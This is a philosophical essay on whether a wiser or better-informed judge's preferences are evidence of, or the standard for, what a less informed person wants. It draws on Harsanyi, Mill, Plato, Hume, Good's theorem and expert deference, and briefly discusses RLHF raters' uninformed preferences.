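# Whether a wiser, more experienced agent's preferences show what a less informed agent truly wants

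## What can it mean to want something other than what you say you want?

People often ask for one thing when another would suit them better, and someone who knows more can sometimes see this before they do. Philosophers have long asked how much authority this gives the better-informed person. Plato and John Stuart Mill both held that whoever has tried two pleasures should judge between them. Economists face the same question when they ask whether getting what you choose makes you better off, and developers of artificial intelligence face it when they train systems on human choices. Much of the disagreement is about whether a better-informed preference is good evidence of what a person wants or determines what that person wants.

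A friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade instead, because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known what was there. This harmless, everyday example comes from a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It illustrates extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what a person would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

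If a friend asks for orange juice and you bring lemonade, you aren't overruling them, but you are guessing why they wanted the juice. If they were thirsty, lemonade will do. If they wanted the taste of oranges, it is a poor substitute and may not be worth bringing. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, separates the features that make a thing worth having as an end from those that make it an effective means to something else. He describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B when only medicine A will cure him. Ron wants the medicine purely for its effect, so a doctor who knows the effects can give him A instead without going against anything he cares about. Most wants are more mixed, and the more someone wants a thing for itself, the riskier it is to substitute something else. You might go to a concert both for the music and to meet friends,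 and Harsanyi notes that an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool can come to enjoy it for itself.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, has a similar case with a useful complication. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists four ways to say what is wrong with simply handing over box A:

- Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and would have been happier with B.
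- He will look back and wish he had chosen B.
- What he wanted all along was "the box containing the diamond", and he only guessed that this was A.
- He would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was.

All four agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose the glass in box A is such a good imitation that Fred never finds out. He feels no disappointment or regret, yet he still hasn't got the diamond he wanted, and he would have picked B had he known. Harsanyi would say that Fred has lost out, because people want real success and affection and would not settle for a convincing illusion of them. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter would disagree.

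Ron and Fred are wrong about facts that somebody could look up, but people can also know the facts and still misjudge what something will be like for them. *Miswanting* (Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) treats wanting as a prediction of liking. It describes ordering a cheeseburger that looks and smells exactly as cheeseburgers always do, and then having no interest in eating it. The person was right about the burger but wrong about their own response to it. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a report on how people predict feelings, we make a similar mistake when we guess how happy a blind person is, because we imagine *becoming* blind instead of *being* blind. Learning the medical facts would probably not correct this error, whereas someone who has been blind for years can answer from experience.

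People don't always want things because they expect to enjoy them, though. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to not thinking clearly. If a fellow patient had tried the drugs and found them wonderful, that would have had no bearing on Freud's choice. Disappointment shows that a want was mistaken only if the person was seeking enjoyment.

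### The kinds of preference

Greaves and Lederman (2016) give a second example in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he must leave the house at 6pm to do so. Leaving at 6.30 would be early enough, and other things equal, he likes being at home. With a few additions, his case can illustrate each of the terms that philosophers and economists use.

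| Kind of preference | Meaning | Ahmed's version |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | What a person says they want now | "I want to leave at six." |
| Revealed | What an observer infers from a person's choices | He walks out at six when he could have stayed longer. |
| Considered | A preference that a person holds after thinking it over with relevant information | He looks at a map, thinks about how much he hates rushing, and settles on 6.15. |
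| Informed | What a person would want if they knew the relevant facts | Had he known how short the journey is, he would want to leave at 6.30. |
| Idealised | What a person would want after a specified improvement, such as full information, vivid imagination or freedom from reasoning errors | Able to picture the whole evening vividly, he might not want to make the trip. |

Revealed preference is attractive because an outsider can check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone. In the simplest version, if you pick X from a set of options that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for you. But Ahmed has the same record of choices as a man who leaves at six because he can't stand his flat. If you told them both how long the journey takes, only Ahmed would change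 his plans. To tell them apart beforehand, you need to know what they believe, which a list of departure times doesn't contain.

Words and choices can also conflict. Harsanyi's heavy smoker, Jack, decides after much thought that he should quit and seeks medical help, but he keeps smoking. Harsanyi thinks Jack's real preference is to quit, and that his desire to smoke happens to win. An economist who infers preferences strictly from choices would have to say that Jack's real preference is to smoke. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo attributes economists' difficulty with such cases to two senses of "preference", one tied to choice and the other to welfare. If that is right, Jack might prefer smoking in one sense and quitting in the other, without contradiction.

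Considered preferences have the merit of being real, because Ahmed has actually done the thinking. The philosopher Gauthier (1986) holds in *Morals by agreement* that rational choice depends on preferences of this sort, which show up in attitudes as well as behaviour and rest on adequate experience and reflection. Much depends on what counts as adequate, since long experience of one option isn't enough to compare it with the others. Harsanyi's habitual coffee drinker has enjoyed his morning coffee for years, but he still can't conclude that coffee is the best drink for him, because he has hardly tried any others.

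Informed and idealised preferences are different in kind because they describe a situation that hasn't happened. Harsanyi admits that his informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Authors also disagree about where to draw the line between informed and idealised preferences. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) calls a preference "informed" if a person can form it from accurate information and careful judgement. He reserves "ideal" for what they would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and cites Harsanyi's 1982 formula under "ideal". It helps to check what a writer means by "informed preferences" before agreeing that they should count.

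How much the agent is improved matters more than what the improvement is called. Ahmed's wish to leave at 6.30 rests on values he already has, because he wants to catch the train and likes being at home. The Ahmed who calls off the trip may have come to care about different things. Greaves and Lederman report that some theorists require an idealised preference to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others let the improvement change those too. They rule out one kind of improvement. If you call a man irrational merely because he wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, you are relying on your own view of what is good for him rather than on his preferences.

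### Three experienced judges

The novice here is the person whose wants are in question, and an experienced judge is anyone with the relevant knowledge or experience. Suppose the novice is a woman who lives in a city and is thinking of moving to a farm. She could ask a neighbour who has lived in both places, wonder what she will think after five years on the farm, or try to imagine a version of herself who knows both lives completely and reasons without error. Writers on this subject easily switch between these judges, though each raises a doubt that the others do not.

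The neighbour exists, can answer questions and may have a track record, but is a different person from the woman. Harsanyi thinks that people share most of their basic desires, such as those for comfort, health, friendship and worthwhile work, yet differ widely in how they rank them and like to satisfy them, even when well informed. But he also endorsed the principle that all people fundamentally rank lives in the same way, provided that each life comes with the tastes of the person living it. Greaves and Lederman argue that this principle is false if "fully informed and rational" has its usual, fairly modest meaning. If they are right, the neighbour's contentment is evidence partly about farms and partly about the neighbour, and the woman has to separate the two.

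The woman's later self has her memories and much of her temperament, but tastes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys evidence that they change through habit, social imitation, hormones and ageing, and quotes Shakespeare's Benedick on the meat that a man loves in his youth and can't endure when he is old. People also adjust their preferences to fit what they have already done. So if the woman is happy on the farm in five years' time, she may have learned what farm life is like, or farm life may have turned her into someone who likes it. Had she stayed in the city, she might have ended up just as happy there. Either way, her later self will have experienced only one of the two outcomes.

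The imagined self avoids these problems because we stipulate that it starts from her tastes and knows both lives. But nobody can ask it anything, so whoever imagines it supplies the answers. It may also no longer be her. Fumagalli quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who holds that a self with a radically different brain "cannot judge my welfare" because it is a different individual. Fumagalli replies that the imagined self needs only accurate information about the options, not a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky raises a related worry with the example of Fred, who comes from a remote people and has never heard of computers. Fred would need years of education to become someone who could write the code of a safe AI. Different versions of him would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

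This is why support for one judge doesn't count as support for the other. A survey might show that people who have moved to farms are good at predicting whether newcomers will like it. That would be a reason to listen to the neighbour, but not to think that an imagined self has a definite opinion. The opposite mistake is more tempting. It sounds almost trivially true that a perfectly informed version of you would choose well for you, and this can make an actual expert seem more trustworthy, even though the expert has partial knowledge and different tastes.

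### Evidence or standard

Whichever judge the woman consults, she might make either of two claims about the judge's answer. The evidential claim is that the experienced judge's preference is good evidence of what the novice wants or would benefit from. The constitutive claim is that the judge's preference for something is what makes it true that the novice wants that thing or would benefit from it.

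Ron can accept the first claim and reject the second. His doctor prefers medicine A, and Ron would be foolish to ignore that. But A serves Ron's purpose because he wants to recover and A works on his kind of pneumonia, not because the doctor prefers it. If the doctor has misread the test results, then the doctor is wrong, and Ron's wish to recover counts in favour of some other drug. On the constitutive claim, a judge who meets the conditions can't make that sort of error, because the judge's preference determines what Ron truly wants.

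Put like that, the constitutive claim looks absurd when the wiser agent is a doctor or neighbour, but much less so when it is an improved version of the novice. Harsanyi defines a person's true interests by that person's own informed preferences. Ideal advisor theories, in which an improved version of a person judges what the actual person should want, make the same type of claim. The philosopher Tim Scanlon, as Harsanyi reports him, reverses the explanation and says that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them. If so, an informed desire is at best a sign that something was already good. Harsanyi answers that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who did not want company, even if they understood how useful friends can be.

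The evidential claim is weaker than the other and seems safer, but its defenders still have to say what the evidence is evidence of. Fumagalli argues, against economists and philosophers who treat people's preferences as mere indicators of their welfare, that it is hard to establish that an indicator is reliable without some theory of what it indicates. The neighbour's advice raises the same problem. To check whether it was right, you could ask whether the woman enjoys the farm, whether she wishes she had stayed, whether she got what she was looking for, or whether she would have gone had she known. These questions match the four complaints about Fred's box, and a neighbour could do well on one and badly on another.

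### Why AI training raises the question

Developers now face a version of this question because AI systems learn partly from the choices and ratings of people who may not know how things will turn out. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people compare or score a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. The alignment target is whatever developers train or design a system to satisfy. Here it is ratings, but it could also be instructions or idealised preferences, as in proposals such as extrapolated volition. Raters mostly judge an answer when they read it. Someone who asks how to invest their savings and gives a clear, confident plan a high score may learn years later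 that the plan was bad. The score sincerely expressed a novice's preference, but that preference was no better informed than Ahmed's wish to leave at six, and a model that learns to get such scores learns to satisfy the preference, including its mistake.

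## How does the argument for trusting the experienced judge run?

In the ninth book of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that the just man lives more happily than the unjust one, and one of his proofs depends on who is fit to judge. Socrates divides people into three types by whether they most love gain, honour or wisdom. Each type has its own pleasures, and each man will say his own life is the most pleasant. The money-maker sees no value in honour or learning unless they bring in money. The man of honour thinks riches vulgar and learning "smoke and nonsense" unless it wins him distinction. The philosopher regards the other pleasures as necessities he would rather do without.

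To break the tie over which life is most pleasant, not which is noblest, Socrates asks what makes anyone a good judge, and his companion Glaucon agrees that nothing is better than experience, wisdom and reason. Of the three men, the philosopher has the most experience. He has known the taste of the other pleasures since childhood. All three know what honour feels like, because rich, brave and wise men all have admirers. But only the philosopher knows the pleasure of understanding how things really are. The lover of gain need never have tasted it, and Glaucon doubts that he could have even if he had wanted to. So the philosopher's ranking counts, and he puts wisdom first, honour second and gain last.

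The philosopher's claim to experience is strongest for pleasures that nobody can avoid, such as food. He has much less experience of making money as an adult. He can't learn from childhood treats what a merchant feels when a risky voyage makes a profit, or from the admiration of a few pupils what a general feels in triumph. He knows his own pleasure deeply and the other two only slightly, but a merchant who had a good teacher as a boy might also claim to know his own pleasure deeply and the philosopher's a little. Socrates adds that reasoning is the philosopher's special instrument, which may help him weigh the experiences he has had but can't make up for those he has missed.

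Plato also explains why someone with narrow experience can feel sure. People in acute pain often say that nothing is pleasanter than relief. Socrates compares them to someone who climbs from the bottom of the world to the middle and, never having seen the top, believes he has reached it. The climber has gone up, but he is wrong about how much higher he could go, and he can't discover his mistake by examining the middle more closely.

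### Mill's competent judges

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill uses an argument very similar to Plato's. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, compares the two passages and finds that both writers are looking for the pleasanter life rather than the nobler one, and that both want judges who can reflect as well as remember. Gibbs suspects that Mill never noticed the resemblance, even when he reread all of Plato in Greek a few years later.

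Utilitarians hold that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, by which Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, had strengthened their case by writing that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill wanted to rank poetry above push-pin while still treating pleasure as the only thing worth having for its own sake. He therefore held that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and he needed a way to tell which are better.

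Mill holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He also gives a stricter test. If these judges would keep one pleasure even though it brought more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, then its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. The judges must be equally able to enjoy both pleasures and in the habit of observing themselves. If they disagree, the majority's verdict is final.

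Mill thinks it is beyond question that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their intellect, imagination and moral feelings. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is more satisfied. He says it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the matter. Mill attributes the preference mostly to a sense of dignity. He adds that a contented person isn't necessarily a happy one, because someone with few capacities for enjoyment can easily satisfy them all.

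A century before Mill, Hume looked for judges of art in much the same way in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He asks for good sense, delicate feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and he calls the joint verdict of critics with all five the true standard of beauty. To explain delicacy, he borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the men could detect things that others missed, which is a real qualification. But it doesn't prove that the wine was good, or that someone who couldn't taste the leather would have enjoyed the wine more without it.

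### The argument in steps

We can state the argument for any novice and any judge. For example, the novice could be the woman in the city who is thinking of moving to a farm, and the judge could be her neighbour who has lived in both places.

1. The novice's preference rests on a prediction of what the options will be like. (She wants to stay because she expects the farm to be lonely.)
2. The experienced judge, who knows both options, predicts this better than the novice does.
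3. The novice would side with the judge after the same experience.
4. So the judge's verdict is better evidence of what the novice wants, or would benefit from, than the novice's present preference is.
5. So the judge's verdict is the standard: it makes it true that the novice wants the thing or would benefit from it. **(Steps 1 to 4 do not establish this.)**

Plato and Mill put most of their effort into step 2. Neither states step 3, but both need it, because otherwise the judge would be an authority only on the judge's own pleasures. Step 1 isn't true of every want, as Freud's refusal of painkillers showed. Where the first three steps hold, step 4, the evidential claim, is a reasonable conclusion.

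Step 5 is the constitutive claim, and it needs a further argument. Ron's doctor was worth consulting but could still be wrong, and Gibbs sees Mill's judges in a similar way. He compares them to people who know all the lecture halls in a university and can therefore say which has the most seats. He also points out that if the judges' consensus determined which pleasure was better, no judge could work out the quality of their own pleasures without first learning what the others had decided. That would be odd, because the consensus is made up of the judges' own verdicts.

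Mill's wording allows both claims. He introduces the test to explain what he *means* by a difference in quality, which sounds constitutive. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, notes that the philosopher Elijah Millgram reads it that way. Saunders himself thinks the judges report a difference that already exists, since we normally suppose that good judges prefer a thing because they can see that it is better. Gibbs agrees, and notes that Mill later describes self-observation, helped by observation of others, as a source of evidence.

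The best case for step 5 is that nobody can go and count pleasures as they could count lecture halls. Mill asks how anyone could decide which of two pains is sharper except by consulting people who have felt both, and concludes that there is "no other tribunal". He may well be right, but judges can be mistaken even when nobody else is able to correct them. They can be tired or forgetful, or too proud to admit what they enjoyed, and if so, their verdict isn't what makes a pleasure better. To get to step 5, you would have to show that a properly qualified judge could not be wrong. Ideal advisor theorists try to do this by improving the judge until no source of error remains, but Mill's judges are ordinary people with wide experience.

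### Objections to Mill's judges

Critics have mostly attacked the earlier steps. Their most familiar objection is that people who know both pleasures often choose the lower one. Hales (2007) gives the example of friends who prefer a can of Budweiser to a fine Belgian-style ale when both are on offer. Hales calls these friends untutored, so Mill can reply that they aren't yet competent judges. That reply is harder to make about someone who loves poetry and still spends most evenings in front of the television.

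Mill attributes such cases to weakness of character. People ruin their health through indulgence while knowing that health is the greater good, so a choice doesn't always reveal what the chooser thinks is better. This is true, but it makes the test harder to apply. If choosing poetry counts as a judgment of what is better and choosing television counts as a lapse, Mill needs independent evidence to tell the two apart. Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, provided such evidence when he decided to quit and went to a doctor, but the viewer who has no regrets and no plans to change has not.

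Many choices of the lower pleasure aren't lapses. Gibbs observes that a very hungry person would rather have a good meal than read a novel, and is right to. Even a symphony by your favourite composer grows dull the tenth time you hear it in a day. He also imagines someone with two sets of friends. One set is brilliant company but cooks indifferently, and the other cooks superbly but is dull. This person enjoys the clever evenings more, yet would not give up the good dinners even for unlimited clever evenings. Mill's judge seems to be allowed to choose only the clever evenings, and Gibbs asks whether wanting some of each is an error.

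How much this weakens Mill's argument depends on what he was claiming. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, describes a reading on which the smallest quantity of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite quantity of a lower one. If that is Mill's view, nobody should ever stop reading a book to eat cake. Crisp (1997), who calls Mill's procedure the "informed preference test", attributes to him the slightly milder view that no amount of certain lower pleasures can outweigh *some* finite amount of certain higher ones. Crisp also says that "higher" and "lower" are relative. He would take the taste of a favourite cappuccino over any amount of scratching an itch, but would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino.

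Saunders thinks that Mill needn't hold either view. Mill says only that *if* judges wouldn't give up one pleasure for any amount of another, the first is vastly better. He doesn't say that judges would refuse the trade whenever two pleasures differ in quality. Saunders uses this to answer two recent critics, Kristin Schaupp and Michael Hauskeller, who object that few people would give up chocolate for any quantity of reading, or sex for any quantity of opera. A person who refuses such a trade may only want variety. To learn which pleasure is better, you have to compare some of one with some of the other, rather than ask people to give one up for good.

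The reply works, but it also undermines Mill's best-known evidence. Someone who refuses to become a fool is refusing to give up a whole class of pleasures permanently, so the refusal may show only that people want to keep both kinds. Gibbs likewise points out that few people would agree to become disembodied spirits, even with endless opportunities for thought. Saunders concedes that Mill may have been wrong to move from comparing two pleasures to comparing two ways of life. When the comparison is fair, the judges may have no preference. Gibbs imagines a keen theatregoer who is also a keen athlete. Offered a fine play or a fine afternoon's sport in equally good conditions, he might like both so much that he can't choose.

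### The tender plant

Some people begin, as Mill puts it, with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble, and end up idle and selfish. They seem well placed to compare the two lives, because they have tried both and settled on the lower one. Mill answers that they never chose it over the other. In most people, he says, the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", killed as easily by lack of use as by hostile treatment, and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company don't exercise it. By the time they devote themselves to inferior pleasures, those are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

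This reply surely has some merit. People do lose languages and musical skills that they stop using, and a man who can no longer follow a poem isn't comparing poetry with cards when he chooses cards. But Mill offers no way to tell a man who has lost the capacity from one who kept it, compared the two and changed his mind. If the only sign of the loss is that he now prefers cards, then everyone who prefers cards is disqualified as a judge, and the remaining judges' agreement is no longer evidence of anything. Mill seems aware that he is short of proof here. He says that he *believes* these people lost the capacity first, and that "it may be questioned" whether anyone equally open to both pleasures ever calmly preferred the lower.

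The same rule could also disqualify the judges Mill wants to keep. If unused capacities die, a Socrates who has spent forty years in argument may no longer be able to enjoy what the fool enjoys. He would remember the fool's pleasures, but Mill requires judges who are equally capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure.

The problem is most serious for step 3, which says that the novice would side with the judge after the same experience. Suppose that a man of fifty lost his capacity for poetry at twenty. You could take him to readings every week for a year and he would be bored at all of them. On Mill's own account, the same experience would not change his preference. Mill can say only that the man *would have* sided with the judge if he had grown up in better surroundings. That is a fact about someone he might have become. It is a good reason to give young people a better education than Mill's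 contemporaries got, but much weaker evidence about how the man should spend his evenings now. Mill thinks that the capacity dies in most young people who lack favourable surroundings, so the man can't be a rare exception.

### Who stays long enough to judge

Even if Mill excludes no one, experienced judges tend to select themselves, because people who dislike something often stop doing it. Suppose a hundred people who know musicals well try opera. Eighty dislike it and stop after two evenings. Twenty keep going for ten years, and nineteen of those prefer it to musicals. Opera wins by nineteen to one if only those twenty count as experienced, but it loses by eighty-one to nineteen if two evenings are enough and those who stopped prefer musicals. Mill doesn't say how much experience a judge needs, and in a case like this the amount required determines which one wins.

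Hume would side with the twenty, because he thinks that first impressions of any work are hurried and confused, and that only practice makes its merits and faults distinct. So the eighty may have left before the opera had a chance to please them. Or the twenty may have had an ear for it from the first night, in which case their delight after ten years gives the others very little evidence about what they would come to enjoy. The panel's verdict would be the same either way, so it would help to hear from people who carried on whether or not they enjoyed it, such as children whose parents made them take music lessons. Plato's philosopher has an advantage here, since he didn't seek out his childhood pleasures and couldn't have avoided them.

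Long practice can also spoil a pleasure. Hume says that a peasant would feel the highest admiration for the crudest painting, and that only someone used to better music would find a common ballad harsh. Inferior work pains the practised critic. He also admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends. A wine expert who winces at a cheap bottle is therefore reporting how it tastes after years of training, and has lost a pleasure that the novice still has. If the novice wants to know what to drink tonight, the expert may be a worse guide than another novice. Hume replies that showy work pleases at first but soon palls, so the beginner would tire of it anyway, and that a delicate taste in art gives its owner the finest enjoyments there are. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much enjoyment it adds and how much it takes away.

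Finally, fully qualified judges disagree. Mill goes by the majority, which is sensible if you are looking for evidence. If seventy out of a hundred people who know both country and city life prefer the country, a woman who knows nothing else about herself has some reason to expect that she would too. The majority's preference is much less appealing as a standard of correctness. The thirty who prefer the city know both lives as well as the seventy do, and it would be strange to tell them they are wrong about which they enjoy more because they are in the minority.

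Hume handles disagreement better. He thinks we can fairly prefer one critic to another who lacks practice or is prejudiced. But some differences come from temperament or age and are nobody's fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume holds that no standard can rank these preferences. We choose favourite authors as we choose friends, because they are like us. The woman in the city could sensibly choose her adviser in the same way, by looking for a neighbour who has tried both lives and shares her temperament.

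## When is a better-informed choice better by the novice's own standards?

If the woman in the city takes advice from a neighbour who shares her temperament, she is betting that what he knows matters more than the remaining differences between them. Decision theory can show when that bet is worth making, given how likely she thinks the various possibilities are and how much she would value each outcome. Her own values are then the standard, and the neighbour's preference counts only as evidence. The easiest case is one without the neighbour, in which she finds out more herself before she decides.

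### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational person can't expect to lose by gathering free information before a decision. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse named Eclipse. He has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything you know about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer's puzzle was why you should bet on the figure that uses more evidence.

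Good's answer is that you can expect to gain more that way. The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Good's result comes down to this inequality:

Σₖ P(k) × maxⱼ EU(j | k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) × EU(j | k)

Here k stands for something you might learn, P(k) for the probability that you will learn it, and EU(j | k) for the expected utility of option j once you have. The left side describes waiting to learn k and then picking the best option, while the right side describes picking one option now and keeping it whatever you learn. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax system. If the government can choose the best system for each state, total income can't be lower than under a single national system, because it could choose the same system everywhere.

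Learning more doesn't improve a choice when the same option is best whatever you learn. For example, a weather forecast has no value to someone who will carry an umbrella anyway.

Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof depends on several assumptions:

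- The information is free in every sense, so getting it costs no money, time or opportunities.
- Looking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure that it's dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
- The person will revise her beliefs correctly, will then choose the best option, and knows this about herself. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson and then picks the worst option available.
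- The utilities stay fixed, which rules out experiences that change what the person cares about.
- Acts count only for what they bring about. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails if an act can also count as good or bad news about something it can't affect.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only what she can expect beforehand. The woman might visit the farm in an unusually gloomy week, decide against it, and miss a life she would have loved, even though visiting was the better plan given what she knew.

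Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for a sensible person. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. At a glance, you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, and you are wrong. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads you to favor the wrong answer in this way. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or the same price for one that pays a dollar if it is even. If you look first, you will always buy the losing ticket, and you know this in advance.

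This depends on the disputed claim that you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that you were left with 52, 53 and 54, you could work out that the hand must be at 53. People with limited experience usually do know what evidence they have. A woman who spends a sunny week on a farm knows that it was sunny and can allow for it. Good's theorem also assumes that she can put a single number on each of her beliefs. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, argue that someone who can't do so may sometimes be permitted to avoid free evidence, though they resist theories that would require avoiding it.

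### Letting an expert decide

Good's theorem is about a person who learns the facts herself, but a neighbour can only give her his opinion of them. Philosophers have usually described deference to an expert with a principle called Reflection, under which you should give something a probability of 70 per cent if you learn that the expert does. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that if you defer to an expert in this way on every question, you should expect decisions based on the expert's probabilities to be at least as good as those based on your own.

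Reflection fails when an expert is unsure that she is the expert. Suppose you want to defer to the best doctor in a hospital, and she is only 70 per cent sure that she is the best. If you learn who she is and adopt all her opinions, you must be certain that she is the best, because you have learned it, and also only 70 per cent sure, because that is her opinion. Yet it makes sense to trust a doctor who has some doubts about her own judgement.

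Some philosophers reply that you should instead adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues think this principle, New Reflection, is too weak. Suppose you think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, while the supposed expert always gives 80 per cent to the wrong side. If she learned that hers were the expert's opinions, she could work out that they favoured the wrong side and correct them, so you can satisfy New Reflection. But if you let her bet for you with her uncorrected opinions, she will lose every time.

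Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use her probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Under this principle, if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain amount, your estimate should be at least that amount too, though it needn't match hers exactly. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

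Hardly anyone deserves this much trust on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to our future selves about how busy we will be next month, but not about how much we should work today. *Local trust*, a follow-up post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes Alice, a weather forecaster whom you trust about rain. You start out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. If you learn that she puts the chance at 75 per cent or more, you move to 75, but if you learn that she puts it at exactly 75, you move only to 70, because she is slightly overconfident at that level.

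You would still rather have Alice bet on rain for you than bet without hearing her forecast, but it would be better to hear the forecast and then bet for yourself. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Alice, who thinks the chance of rain is 75 per cent, would buy it for you. After hearing her forecast, you would value the ticket at only 70 cents, so you wouldn't buy it.

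### Knowing the facts and sharing the tastes

Dorst and colleagues assume that you take only probabilities from the expert and use your own values. A neighbour who recommends the farm may be basing that advice on their own values as well as their estimate of the probabilities.

Suppose how much the woman would enjoy the farm depends on the nearby village. Moving is worth 10 to her if the village is sociable and 0 if it is lonely, while staying in the city is worth 5 either way. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the village is sociable. If she decides alone, she will move, because the farm has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5. A neighbour who knew the village and always chose what was best for her would send her there only if it was sociable. If the neighbour chose, she would get 10 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 8.

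Suppose the neighbour picks the right option for her with probability c, whatever the village is like. If it is sociable, she gets 10 when he is right and 5 when he is wrong. If it is lonely, she gets 5 when he is right and 0 when he is wrong. Obeying him is worth 0.6 × (5 + 5c) + 0.4 × 5c, or 3 + 5c. This is more than the 6 she can expect from ignoring him only if c is above 0.6. She would do better to ignore a neighbour who is right 55 per cent of the time, even though he is more accurate than a coin toss.

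He can go wrong by misjudging the village or by having different tastes. Suppose he reads the village correctly with probability 0.9 and ranks the options as she does with probability 0.6. Otherwise he loves solitude and his ranking is the reverse of hers, so he recommends the farm when he thinks the village is lonely and the city when he thinks it is sociable. If his tastes are independent of his accuracy, he can recommend correctly by being right about the village and sharing her tastes (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), or by being wrong about the village and having the opposite tastes, which cancels the mistake (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). The probability c that he recommends correctly is therefore 0.58, and obeying him is worth 5.9. Although he is very good at judging villages, she would do slightly better on her own. If the probability that he shares her ranking rises to 0.7, c rises to 0.66 and obeying him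 is worth 6.3.

She doesn't have to obey him, though. If she hears the recommendation of the neighbour with c = 0.58 and then decides for herself, she still gets 6. When he recommends the city, her probability that the village is sociable falls from 0.6 to about 0.52, but the farm remains the better choice at any probability above 0.5, so she moves whatever he says. The table compares several neighbours, assuming that she knows how reliable each one is and how likely he is to share her tastes.

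| Reads the village correctly | Shares her ranking | Value if she obeys | Value if she hears his recommendation, then decides | Value if she hears only what he thinks of the village, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Factual skill can't make up for a poor match in tastes. Even if a neighbour is never wrong about the village, his recommendation adds nothing if there is only a 0.6 chance that he shares the novice's ranking. The third step of the argument for trusting experienced judges, that the novice would side with the judge after the same experience, is therefore very important, and good evidence that the neighbour understands farms doesn't establish it.

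Given the last column, she should probably ask him what the village is like instead of what she should do, then judge his answer by her own tastes. That works only if his tastes don't affect his description. Someone who likes solitude may call a village "overrun" when another person would call it friendly. The neighbour in the last row is a useful adviser because she knows his tastes are the opposite of hers and can do the reverse of what he recommends. People sometimes use film critics this way.

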